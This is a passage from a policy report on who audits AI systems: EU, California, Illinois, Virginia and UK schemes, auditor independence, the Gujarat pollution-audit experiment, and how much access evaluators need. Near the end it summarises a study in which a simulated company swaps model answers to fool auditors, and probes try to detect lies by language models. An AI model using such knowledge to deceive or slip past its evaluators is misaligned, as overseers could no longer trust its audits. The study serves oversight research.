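An assessor has nowhere to apply if its country has no notifying authority. Member states had to name at least one by 2 August 2025. A week before the deadline, *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that 13 had not publicly announced the authorities the Act requires: the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Austria, Portugal, Greece, Malta, Sweden, Estonia, Slovakia, Hungary, Romania and Croatia. Less than eight months later, the Dutch accreditation council approved DEKRA and BSI.

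Some countries have since designated a notifying authority, but at least six still had none in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's count.

Designation could take a while even where an authority exists. In May 2026 Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, wrote that the procedures could begin only after the EU and national governments had adopted implementing acts, perhaps in early 2027. It complained that lawmakers had left almost two years largely unused. Its members mainly worry about AI in medical devices, where the rules start in August 2028. The rules for biometric systems start sooner, in December 2027. If assessors of those systems also have to wait until early 2027, less than a year will remain to designate the assessors and examine the products.

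### ISO/IEC 42006

A company that wants its AI management system certified to ISO/IEC 42001 hires a certification body. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for these bodies, adding to those in ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. A certification body must show that its audit teams understand AI and its risks, and that it allows enough time for each audit.

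A national accreditation body can check all this, partly by sitting in on audits, and can withdraw accreditation if the certifier falls short. But certifiers don't need accreditation to sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. A buyer may not notice that a certifier lacks accreditation for that standard, especially if the certifier truthfully calls itself accredited because it holds an older accreditation for information security.

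A certifier that meets ISO/IEC 42006 should be able to tell whether the CV vendor has a routine for testing each release for bias. It does not need to be able to run the test itself, and it might not recognise a badly designed test.

### California's designation scheme

SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can become an independent verification organisation (IVO). According to the law's final text on GovBuddy, an applicant must submit its qualifications, the benchmarks and methods it plans to use, and documents that let the agency verify its claims. At a minimum, the agency must consider whether the applicant can assess AI risks and choose measures for them, has staff with "sufficient technical expertise", and can manage conflicts of interest and stay independent.

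The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must take account of misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, failure to follow appropriate standards, and any conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity or competence. Each IVO will report once a year on its methods and on any changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence.

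Legislators left the hardest part, defining "sufficient technical expertise", to the agency. The phrase could mean a doctorate, five years in the industry, or success in finding faults in a test system. Working groups will help to write the criteria, and they must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology, but they will be advising on who is fit to examine their employers. The agency has to consult labour, consumer and civil society groups only "as appropriate".

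Using an IVO is voluntary, but Illinois will require audits of the largest AI developers from 1 January 2028, the same day California's criteria are due. Those developers may therefore choose their first auditors before California has designated any.

### California's register

AB 1405 sets a much lower bar for entry. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. Such an audit examines the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An IVO that does these audits will have to register. A researcher who tests a hiring website from outside probably won't have to, because she examines the site's outputs and has no client.

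An auditor registers by filing:

- its name and contact details
- the California laws under which it does audits
- any certifications or accreditations it holds
- a description of its services in up to 500 words
- a standard operating procedure that refers to the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claims about its accuracy.

The auditor may redact trade secrets from the procedure. An earlier draft of the law required enough detail for an outsider to judge whether the auditor met industry standards, but the final version does not.

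The law doesn't require the agency to test applicants or verify what they file, but each audit team must collectively have the knowledge and skills for the job, including specialised expertise where the subject needs it. The agency will probably hear of a violation only if someone reports one through its website. It may then investigate, and a violation is grounds for removing the auditor and referring the case to the Attorney General. Before being removed, the auditor gets written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal.

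Someone who has never trained a model could therefore get on the register as easily as the two engineers bidding for the CV tool. The vendor could still use the register to see which standards each bidder claims to follow. It would be more useful if it showed complaints, but the law requires the agency only to keep them and share them with other state agencies as needed for enforcement.

Registered auditors must also show their registration number in their advertising. The state will say on its website that registration is not an endorsement, but people who see the advert may never visit the website.

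#### The exemption for accountants

Licensed accountants have to register too, but if they follow their profession's rules on audit reports, independence and competence, the law treats them as meeting its own. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates.

This spares accountants from following two overlapping sets of rules, and their profession has long enforced its own. But those rules were written for accounting and assurance work in general. An accounting firm that bids to audit the CV tool will find it easiest to meet the law's requirements, but it may not be the bidder most likely to detect a biased model.

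#### The cost

The agency expects the scheme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year, which would keep out most small firms. The estimate also mentions the state's General Fund, so taxpayers may pay part of the cost.

### The dispute over missing standards

A coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the state was acting too early. The coalition said there were no comprehensive standards, too few qualified auditors and no clear system of oversight, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025). It argued that audits would be costly and inconsistent, and that poor ones would damage trust in auditing. It preferred to encourage voluntary outside reviews or self-assessments first. BSA, a software industry group, also called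 SB 813 premature and wanted California to build on national and international accreditation instead of creating its own scheme.

Staff of the Assembly's privacy committee conceded that the field lacked a comprehensive standard, but argued that companies' tests of their own systems were just as unregulated. They said auditors could borrow methods from other safety-critical fields, such as setting out each claim with the argument and evidence for it, and they expected better practices to develop as audits became more common. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, called its requirements "very basic" and a starting point.

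The coalition is right that audits can be inconsistent. Two registered auditors could examine the same CV tool with different methods and reach opposite conclusions, and AB 1405 requires them to follow recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". But self-assessment has the same problem and is less independent. The objection is also weaker against a register, which doesn't force anyone to buy an audit, than against a law that makes audits compulsory.

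BSA's argument for using existing accreditation seems the strongest of these, because accreditors already have ways to check competence that California would otherwise have to invent. SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards as far as practicable, so the agency could accept accreditation as part of an application.

### Virginia and the UK

Virginia considered going further than California. According to VPAP (2026), which tracks the state's politics, a bill introduced in January would have let verification organisations apply to the state's information technology agency for a licence, with an advisory board to help license and audit them. Legislators turned the bill into a study.

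The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) requires the commission to study whether a framework for independent verification organisations is feasible. The commission must consider the size of the risks, whether anyone can measure them, what other states do, and the cost. If it recommends a framework, it must also assess whether licensing is workable and which agency could run it. The report was due on 1 November 2026, and the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) sets aside $25,000 for the work. The Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if all goes as planned.

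The study concerns standards for preventing personal injury and property damage. A licence based on it might therefore not show whether an auditor can recognise discrimination, but an employer could easily assume that it did.

In its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* of September 2025, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology considered certifying individual professionals, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting firms. It favoured starting with the professionals because the technical standards needed for the other options were still immature. It planned to bring together experts to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills an assessor needs, and announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

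Judging auditors on their skills first makes sense when nobody agrees on methods, since a competent auditor can at least explain and defend the method she chose. But a voluntary code binds only those who sign it, and a careless auditor has little reason to sign unless clients ask for it.

### What an auditor needs to know

The three bidders for the CV tool would probably find different problems. The accounting firm knows how to test controls and evidence, so it would pick 20 releases at random, ask for the bias test from each, and discover that the vendor had skipped four. But it might accept the other 16 tests without noticing that the test data contained almost no applicants over 50.

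The engineers would probably notice that. They could also retrain the model without certain inputs and find that the model marks down career breaks. But they may not know how to check whether the vendor gave them the version it sells, and they may decide that a ratio of 0.82 leaves nothing more to investigate.

The employment clinic would ask whether the vendor can justify the penalty for career breaks, and whether a less harmful test would serve the same purpose. The clinic would need help to measure the penalty.

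People affected by the tool know things that the bidders may not think of. An applicant who uses a screen reader can explain that the online form scrambles her work history before the model sees it. An auditor who looks only at scores would conclude that she was a weak candidate. Few admission rules cover whether an auditor talks to such people.

No single person is likely to have all of this knowledge, so AB 1405 is right to judge the team as a whole. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, takes a similar view in its framework for AI audits, quoted in the Assembly staff's analysis: it doesn't expect auditors to be experts on every topic, and accepts that they may need outside help with tasks such as deciphering algorithms. But auditors have to know enough to realise when they need help, and a list of qualifications gives little evidence of that.

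A practical test would give better evidence. A regulator could give every applicant the same CV-screening tool with several planted faults, such as a skipped test, a proxy for sex and a mislabelled software version, and see how many each team found. Testing laboratories already do similar exercises, in which several of them measure the same sample. The regulator would need new faults each time, because the old ones would soon become known.

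### Are there enough auditors?

The evidence for a shortage of auditors is patchy. In a letter opposing a related bill that would have required audits, CalChamber (2025) warned that the few existing auditors could charge inflated fees. The Assembly staff answered that many auditing firms already existed, largely because of New York City's law, and named Holistic AI, Rocket-Hire and Babl. They also pointed to professional bodies that now train and certify individuals.

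The number of AI auditors depends a lot on who counts as one. In 2024 the British government estimated that 524 companies in the UK sold AI assurance, but only 84 of them specialised in it. Even the specialists may mainly sell software or advice and do few audits.

The shortage is clearest where the entry requirements are strict. By the end of March 2026, Europe had two bodies accredited for biometric systems, one of them temporarily. If the harmonised standards arrive late, every biometric provider may need a notified body. The EU had a similar shortage after it tightened its rules on medical devices. Too few notified bodies were ready to recertify existing products, and in 2023 lawmakers extended the deadlines by several years.

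Oakland Privacy, which supported AB 1405, expects people to move into auditing once there is demand for it. This is probably right over five or ten years, but until then a lawmaker who makes audits compulsory has to accept some waits for audits or some weak auditors. Waits seem better for police face search, where a bad certificate could help get an innocent person arrested. For a low-stakes tool, a basic register of auditors and published reports may be enough at first. A lawmaker can also phase in the requirement, starting with the largest companies, so that auditors gain experience before everyone needs them.

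### A checklist for buyers and regulators

A buyer can check most of the following in an afternoon:

1. Look up the auditor on the admitting body's own list, not in the auditor's brochure. For a notified body, that is the Commission's public list. For an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, it is the national accreditation body's website.
2. Compare the scope with the job. Accreditation for information security or emotion recognition is no evidence that an auditor can assess a CV tool.
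3. Check that the admission was valid on the date of the audit, particularly if it was temporary.
4. Ask who will do the work, including any subcontractors, and what similar systems they have examined.
5. Ask for a past report, with the client's name removed if necessary, and find out whether the auditor has ever given an unfavourable conclusion.
6. Ask which member of the team understands the law that applies, and how the team will hear from people the system affects.

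A regulator that is designing an admission scheme has more to decide:

1. Who verifies an applicant's claims before it starts work? If nobody does, the register should say so next to the auditor's name.
2. Does the applicant have to find faults in a real or simulated system, or only describe its methods?
3. Can the public see complaints that the regulator has upheld, as well as suspensions and removals?
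4. What happens to earlier certificates when an auditor loses its admission? Someone has to tell the buyers, and decide which systems need a new audit first.

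## Paying auditors and keeping them independent

Even if the vendor of the CV tool hires the most capable of its three bidders, the vendor still chose that auditor, pays it, agreed with it on what to examine, and will decide whether to rehire it next year. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. Self-review gets the lowest grade. Review by a second team under the same management ranks higher, and review by a separate organisation that the auditee pays ranks higher still. Most third-party audits of algorithms today are of this last kind. For the top grade, someone other than the auditee must appoint and pay the auditor, and the auditor must have enforceable rights of access.

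### How a finding gets softer without a lie

Before choosing an auditor, the vendor can ask each bidder how it would test for bias. One bidder might calculate an impact ratio for each job, while another might calculate a single ratio for all jobs combined. A vendor that suspects bias in a few jobs can hire the second bidder, whose combined ratio may hide that bias even if the auditor follows its proposed method exactly.

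The fee can also limit what an auditor finds. Suppose the fee covers 20 days of work, and on day 18 the auditor notices that scores drop for applicants over 50. Following this up would cost the auditor money, so it writes "we recommend further analysis of age" and stops. The sentence is true, but few readers would guess that the auditor had already seen the drop.

A vendor can limit the audit to its standard product even when most customers use modified versions. The auditor will probably mention this limit in the report, but the vendor can leave it out of its adverts.

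The hope of being rehired matters most for judgement calls. If the vendor skipped the bias test for four releases out of 20, an auditor could call that a serious failure or an "opportunity for improvement". An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to choose the milder phrase, and may sincerely come to think it fairer. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues consider a fee that doesn't depend on the result necessary but not enough. The auditor may still expect future work or continued access to depend on the result.

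Concern for its reputation may not be enough to keep an auditor independent, even when outsiders could recognise a bad audit. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) notes that in financial markets, one client's fees can outweigh the damage to the firm's name, and people in the firm may gain by being known as accommodating. The danger is greatest when the client also pays the firm for consulting.

### The Gujarat experiment

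The best evidence on whether these incentives matter comes from pollution control. Since 1996, the High Court in the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gas, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The scheme already had safeguards. Audit teams needed relevant degrees, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

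*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the system was largely corrupt anyway. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

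Working with the regulator, the economists ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen half, they changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the work and left a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
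- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of those plants without warning.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne dust, while the re-checks found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-check readings. Auditors had apparently been inventing readings low enough to pass and unremarkable enough to avoid attention.

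Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%, but some remained, as 39% of dust readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of re-checks.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that hired them. Recruiting more honest firms therefore doesn't explain the improvement. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to be impartial. The experiment is some evidence that different incentives can overcome this.

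About six months after the last audits, pollution at the plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group. That estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped. The decline came mostly from wastewater and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or power to about a tenth of the plants, so they had good reason to fear an honest report.

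The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the economists introduced them together. They argue that each needs the others. Without re-checks, auditors paid higher fees can still take bribes, and re-checks do little if plants can still choose a lenient auditor. Random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the work. Weaker evidence points to two separate effects. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, and auditors under the old system became more accurate after a re-check at one of the plants they audited.

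Gujarat reformed its system in 2015. The regulator now requires random assignment, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* from J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong. The new rules also require someone to double-check the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. The regulator also adopted fixed fees, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

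### What carries over to AI

A second inspector can measure the dust from a chimney to check whether the first one reported it correctly. The nearest equivalent in AI is a figure such as an impact ratio. If the vendor keeps the exact software version and the test data, another auditor can rerun the test and should get the same number. A regulator could re-check a fifth of all hiring audits this way, but it would first have to require vendors to keep those files. Otherwise, the second auditor might be testing a product that the vendor had updated since the first audit.

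Much of an AI audit consists of judgments that have no correct answer to check against. Two honest auditors may disagree about whether a penalty for career breaks is justified, or whether a frontier developer's safeguards are adequate. If a regulator paid auditors for agreeing with whoever re-checks their work, they would learn to guess that person's opinion. A re-check could still establish whether an auditor opened the files it cites and ran the tests it describes.

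Payment seems to affect judgements as well as measurements. Duflo and colleagues describe a study of companies rated by two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Random assignment also needs a reasonably large market. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all certified for the same routine job. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and few outsiders can examine them well, so a random draw might produce an auditor who lacks the right skills or also works for a competitor. Random assignment suits hiring tools better, if the regulator draws only from firms that have shown they can audit them.

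Perhaps the most useful lesson for AI is that Gujarat's rotation rule, staff qualification requirements and threat of decertification failed while plants could still choose their auditors and few people checked the reports. Lawmakers tend to start with such safeguards because they are cheap.

### Enron and the PIP implants

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Early the next year, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client, noted that Enron's payments could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's own accounting experts, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from overseeing the account.

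A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice by shredding Enron documents, and the conviction ended its auditing business. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions. Neither the jury nor the Court decided whether the audits had been negligent.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors of listed companies from selling those companies most kinds of consulting and made lead audit partners rotate after five years. It also moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. However, the company still pays its auditor, and Congress did not require it to change audit firms, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had recommended that.

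The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. Several hundred thousand women received its implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. It announced its inspections in advance, and PIP hid the industrial gel before each visit. The French regulator uncovered the fraud in 2010.

PIP went bankrupt, so patients sued the certifier. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or read the manufacturer's business records, but had to act if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left compensation to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected one patient's claim in 2017, but ruled in another case in 2020 that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients. In 2021, a Paris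 appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

One argument for holding auditors liable is that an auditor may be the only party left with money when a manufacturer collapses. But women waited more than a decade for some of these rulings, and a surprise visit might have exposed the fraud years earlier. EU law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to makers of medical devices. The AI Act requires periodic audits of a provider's quality system but does not specify that any of them must be unannounced.

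### HireVue and pymetrics

Two audits of hiring tools in 2020 and 2021 led to arguments about scope and publicity. For one of them, HireVue, which sells software for assessing recorded job interviews, hired ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. In January 2021 HireVue announced that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", quoting the audit. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution objected that ORCAA had examined only HireVue's ready-made tests for early-career applicants. He also criticised HireVue for making readers accept restrictions before downloading the report.

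ORCAA had a reasonable case for its scope. It audits algorithms in a particular setting and asks whom they could fail there, because the same software can be harmful in some uses but not others. Its report also included recommendations, such as examining how the software handles different accents. But HireVue wrote the press release, and most people who heard about the audit probably never saw the report.

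Pymetrics paid Northeastern University roughly $100,000 for its audit. The published paper lists pymetrics employees, including the chief executive, among its authors, perhaps because it describes how the company builds its models as well as how the academics tested them. Critics could fairly ask how independent the audit was, especially since the team had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule. The academics could answer that outsiders could see the source code only with the company's cooperation, and that they had published their contract and a list of what they left out.

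Both companies paid for their audits, but the pymetrics audit was much easier to check. An auditor can insist on a contract that lets it publish the full report and correct any misleading quotation. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms for frontier audits, partly to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. They also point to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

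### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator assigns the auditor | Shopping for a lenient auditor, and fear of losing the client | The regulator needs a pool of qualified auditors and has to match their skills to the job |
| Pooled fees | Dependence on the auditee's money | Someone has to set the price, and a low one buys a superficial audit |
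| Rotation | Overfamiliarity, and mistakes that one auditor keeps missing | Each new auditor has to learn the system, and the auditee may still choose the next one |
| Ban on consulting for the auditee | Going easy to protect a bigger contract, and checking one's own advice | Small specialist firms lose income |
| Cooling-off period between jobs | Auditors who hope the auditee will hire them, and former staff who judge their old work | A small profession loses some of its experts for a time |
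| Auditor liability | Careless work | Insurance costs, cautious wording and long court cases |
| Re-checks by a public body | Invented or skipped tests | Public staff, access to the system, and something that can be measured again |

Of these measures, the Gujarat experiment supports only assigning auditors, paying them from pooled fees and re-checking their work, and it supports them only in combination. The other measures are easier to adopt, but they leave the auditee in charge of hiring the auditor.

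Another option is to limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields typically use a threshold of 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. A specialist in frontier AI might have only three or four possible clients, so they suggest the limit may need to be higher. Auditors could also take on other work to spread their income.

Conflicts of interest from shareholdings are hard to avoid because many experts on frontier AI own equity in their former employers, and shares in a private company are difficult to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, and require everyone else on the team to disclose any they hold. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, they would let those who recently left the company do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors,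 but not lead the audit.

Lawyers disagree about how far liability should go. Under a negligence rule, an injured person must show that the auditor was careless. Under strict liability, the auditor pays even if it was careful, which gives it the strongest reason to refuse doubtful clients. Langenbucher concludes that importing strict liability from financial markets would be inadequate for AI auditors. She prefers rules on accreditation and independence, along with a body inside the client company, similar to an audit committee, that deals with the auditor. Her approach seems right while audit methods are unsettled, because an auditor that must pay for every harm it failed to predict may refuse the work or charge more than a small vendor can afford. Liability for negligence would still apply to an auditor that never opened the test files.

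### What the new laws require

California and Illinois regulate payment and conflicts of interest, but the auditee still hires the auditor.

| | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay that depends on the result | Barred | No express ban, but the general independence rule probably covers it | Barred |
| Financial ties | Must not affect the auditor's judgement | Barred if they could reasonably be expected to impair independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other |
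| Consulting | Left to the state agency's rules on conflicts | No auditing of one's own work | No express rule |
| Moving between jobs | Left to the agency | No job talks during the audit, and a one-year wait for some former staff | No express rule |
| Compulsory rotation | No | No | No |

SB 813 lets an independent verification organisation accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but the organisation must not depend on that company for its operations or management. Companies don't have to hire one, so a company can avoid an organisation with a reputation for strictness by using a different one or none.

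AB 1405 became weaker on its way through the legislature. A committee analysis from April 2025 describes a draft that would have barred auditors from taking a job with an auditee for 12 months after an audit. The final text, which CalMatters reproduces, only forbids individuals to seek or accept such a job while they are working on the audit. Someone could therefore sign a favourable report about the CV tool and ask the vendor for a job as soon as the audit ends.

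A 12-month rule for people moving from an auditee to an audit firm survived in a narrower form. An audit firm may not assign someone to an audit if, in the previous year, they had material responsibility for, or took a material part in, the subject of the audit while at the auditee. An engineer who built the CV tool would have to wait, but a former salesperson might not, unless the general rule on conflicts applied. The state agency can add stricter standards.

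The Illinois General Assembly bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The ban clearly covers shares, but the law does not define "financial interest", so it's uncertain whether a large consulting contract counts. The audit report must name everyone involved and explain how the auditor manages conflicts of interest. The audit is annual, so the developer decides every year whether to rehire the same auditor.

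The EU's Digital Services Act is stricter about timing. An auditor of a very large platform must not have sold it other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It also can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform still chooses and pays its auditor. When a biometric system sold to police needs an outside assessment, a public authority acts as the notified body, which is probably the closest European equivalent to the top grade of independence.

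None of the three American laws has a regulator assign auditors, collect their fees or routinely repeat their tests. Brundage and colleagues called for progress by the end of 2026 towards paying auditors in ways that don't make them directly dependent on the company they audit.

### Auditors that use the auditee's model

An auditor can be financially independent and still share the auditee's blind spots. Some auditors now use AI models to read documents or search for faults, and the model may be the same one that the auditee's product runs on. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* treats this as a separate kind of dependence. If the auditee misses a fault with probability p₁, the auditor misses it with probability p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

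P(both miss it) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)]

Suppose two auditors each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of faults get past both, but this rises to 5.5% if the misses have a correlation of 0.5. Assigning auditors at random or pooling their fees would not reduce this correlation, but an auditor could reduce it by using a different model from the other's and having people check a sample of the results.

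### Money from donors and governments

Some evaluators avoid payment from AI companies. METR, a US non-profit that tests frontier models, relies on donations and does not charge developers for its evaluations. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic among the first frontier AI audits, and place it at the lowest of their assurance levels. But an evaluator that takes no money from a company may still need its goodwill to get access.

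Donors have interests too. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the largest funders of AI safety research, was an early investor in Anthropic. Donors also influence which problems get attention. A donor who worries about engineered pandemics may see little reason to pay for an audit of a warehouse's hiring software.

Undisclosed funding is a greater problem. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a test of AI models by the research group Epoch AI, and had access to most of the questions. Mathematicians who had written questions for the test didn't learn this until late 2024. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open. Readers needed to know about the funding when OpenAI announced a high score, although the funding doesn't prove that any score was wrong.

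Publicly funded evaluators do not need to please a client, but the government can change what they examine. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A government also has a conflict of interest when it commissions tests of software that its police use, as the Home Office did with Cognitec's face search.

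Funding examiners through a compulsory levy can limit such influence. The US board that oversees auditors of listed companies, created after the Enron scandal, gets most of its money from mandatory fees on those companies and on brokers. No company can withhold its fee because it dislikes an inspection, though the Securities and Exchange Commission still approves the board's budget and appoints its members.

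## Getting access and testing anonymously

An auditor that doesn't depend on the vendor's money may still need the vendor to provide access to the system. It can ask for that access, or demand it if the law allows. It can also test the system from outside as a customer, ideally without the vendor knowing that it is the auditor.

### What each kind of access reveals

| What the auditor gets | What it can find out about the CV tool | What it can't |
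|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Whether changing a name changes the score | Why the score changed |
| Model internals | Whether the model has learned a stand-in for sex, such as career breaks | How recruiters use the score |
| Training data and documents | Where the vendor got the CVs it trained on, and what it knew about bias | Whether staff follow the documents |
| Staff interviews | Who chose the cut-off, and whether recruiters feel free to overrule the tool | Whether people remember correctly and speak candidly |
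| Records of real use | Selection rates, notices to applicants and the handling of complaints | Who never applied |

An auditor can often detect discrimination from a hiring tool's outputs alone. The outputs don't show whether the vendor had a lawful reason to collect the CVs it trained the tool on, so a privacy audit also requires the training data and the documents about it. To judge whether rejected applicants have a real remedy, the auditor needs the employer's records of complaints. Assessing human oversight usually requires both records and interviews. A log can show that a recruiter overruled the tool twice in 1,000 cases, but the auditor may have to interview her to learn that her manager complained both times.

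*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to the model itself into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect the whole model and retrain it. Brundage and colleagues use "outside-the-box" for access to source code, training data and the company's own test results, which an evaluator can have with or without a view inside the model.

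Audits also depend on how much time and background information evaluators get. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. They suggest that black-box access and minimal information might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in capabilities calls for grey-box access and substantial information. They would reserve white-box access for cases such as when a release decision depends on the result. They believe these levels match what the EU's code of practice means by "appropriate" access, a term the code leaves vague.

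Companies have good reasons to hesitate before giving evaluators deeper access. An evaluator can work out details of a model's design from its word probabilities, and one who works for several companies may carry secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with measures that other industries use, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms. For now, frontier developers often allow only black-box access.

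### How far data can replace access

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what an auditor loses by seeing less. They simulated three audit tasks, training a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job in each. They varied how deep the probe's access to the model went, how much data it had, and its size, which was their measure of compute.

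For fairness, they built 1,650 small classifiers and used the probe to estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions from between 4 and 100 queries. With a reasonably large probe, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, which the auditor can already see.

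Catching a dishonest company was harder. In tests on 1,500 other classifiers, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's answer to a query with its answer to a different one, as a company might do to look fairer. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random faked answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. With access only to yes-or-no answers, the probe scored about 0.50, no better than guessing, however much data or compute it had. Access to the raw scores and all the hidden layers (the model's intermediate calculations) raised the average to about 0.69.

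In the last task, the probe had to detect lies by four language models. Here data could partly make up for access:

| Replies the probe trained on | Hidden layers it could see | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | None | 0.90 |
| 100 | One | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | One | 0.98 |

For one model, made by the French company Mistral, more data could fully make up for the missing layers. But lie detection worked much less well on unfamiliar kinds of lies. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie the probes had trained on to 0.67 on others, and extra data sometimes made detection worse.

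The exact numbers probably won't carry over to real audits, because the small classifiers used only five input features and artificial data, and the researchers could train their probes on cases where they knew the right answer. The broad pattern is still useful. An auditor who wants to know the CV tool's selection rates should probably bargain for more queries before asking to see inside the model. If the auditor suspects the vendor is faking the answers, more queries may not help unless the vendor can't tell which ones come from the auditor.

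### What EU law lets examiners see

The EU's AI Act mostly provides access to data before model internals. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body gets full access to the training, validation and test data where relevant and necessary for its work. It can also enter the premises where the provider develops the system. Inspecting the model itself is a last resort, as reading source code is for regulators.

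That order protects trade secrets and suits a fairness audit. It works less well for checking whether the provider is honest, because Goyal and colleagues found that access to the model's internals mattered most for that. A notified body that suspects faked answers would first have to exhaust the methods least likely to expose them.

In July 2026 the European Union also gave inspectors from the Commission's AI Office the power to question staff on site and record the answers. The power applies only to systems the office supervises, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. An inspector could ask an engineer whether the version under test is the one customers use.

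### Six days at OpenAI

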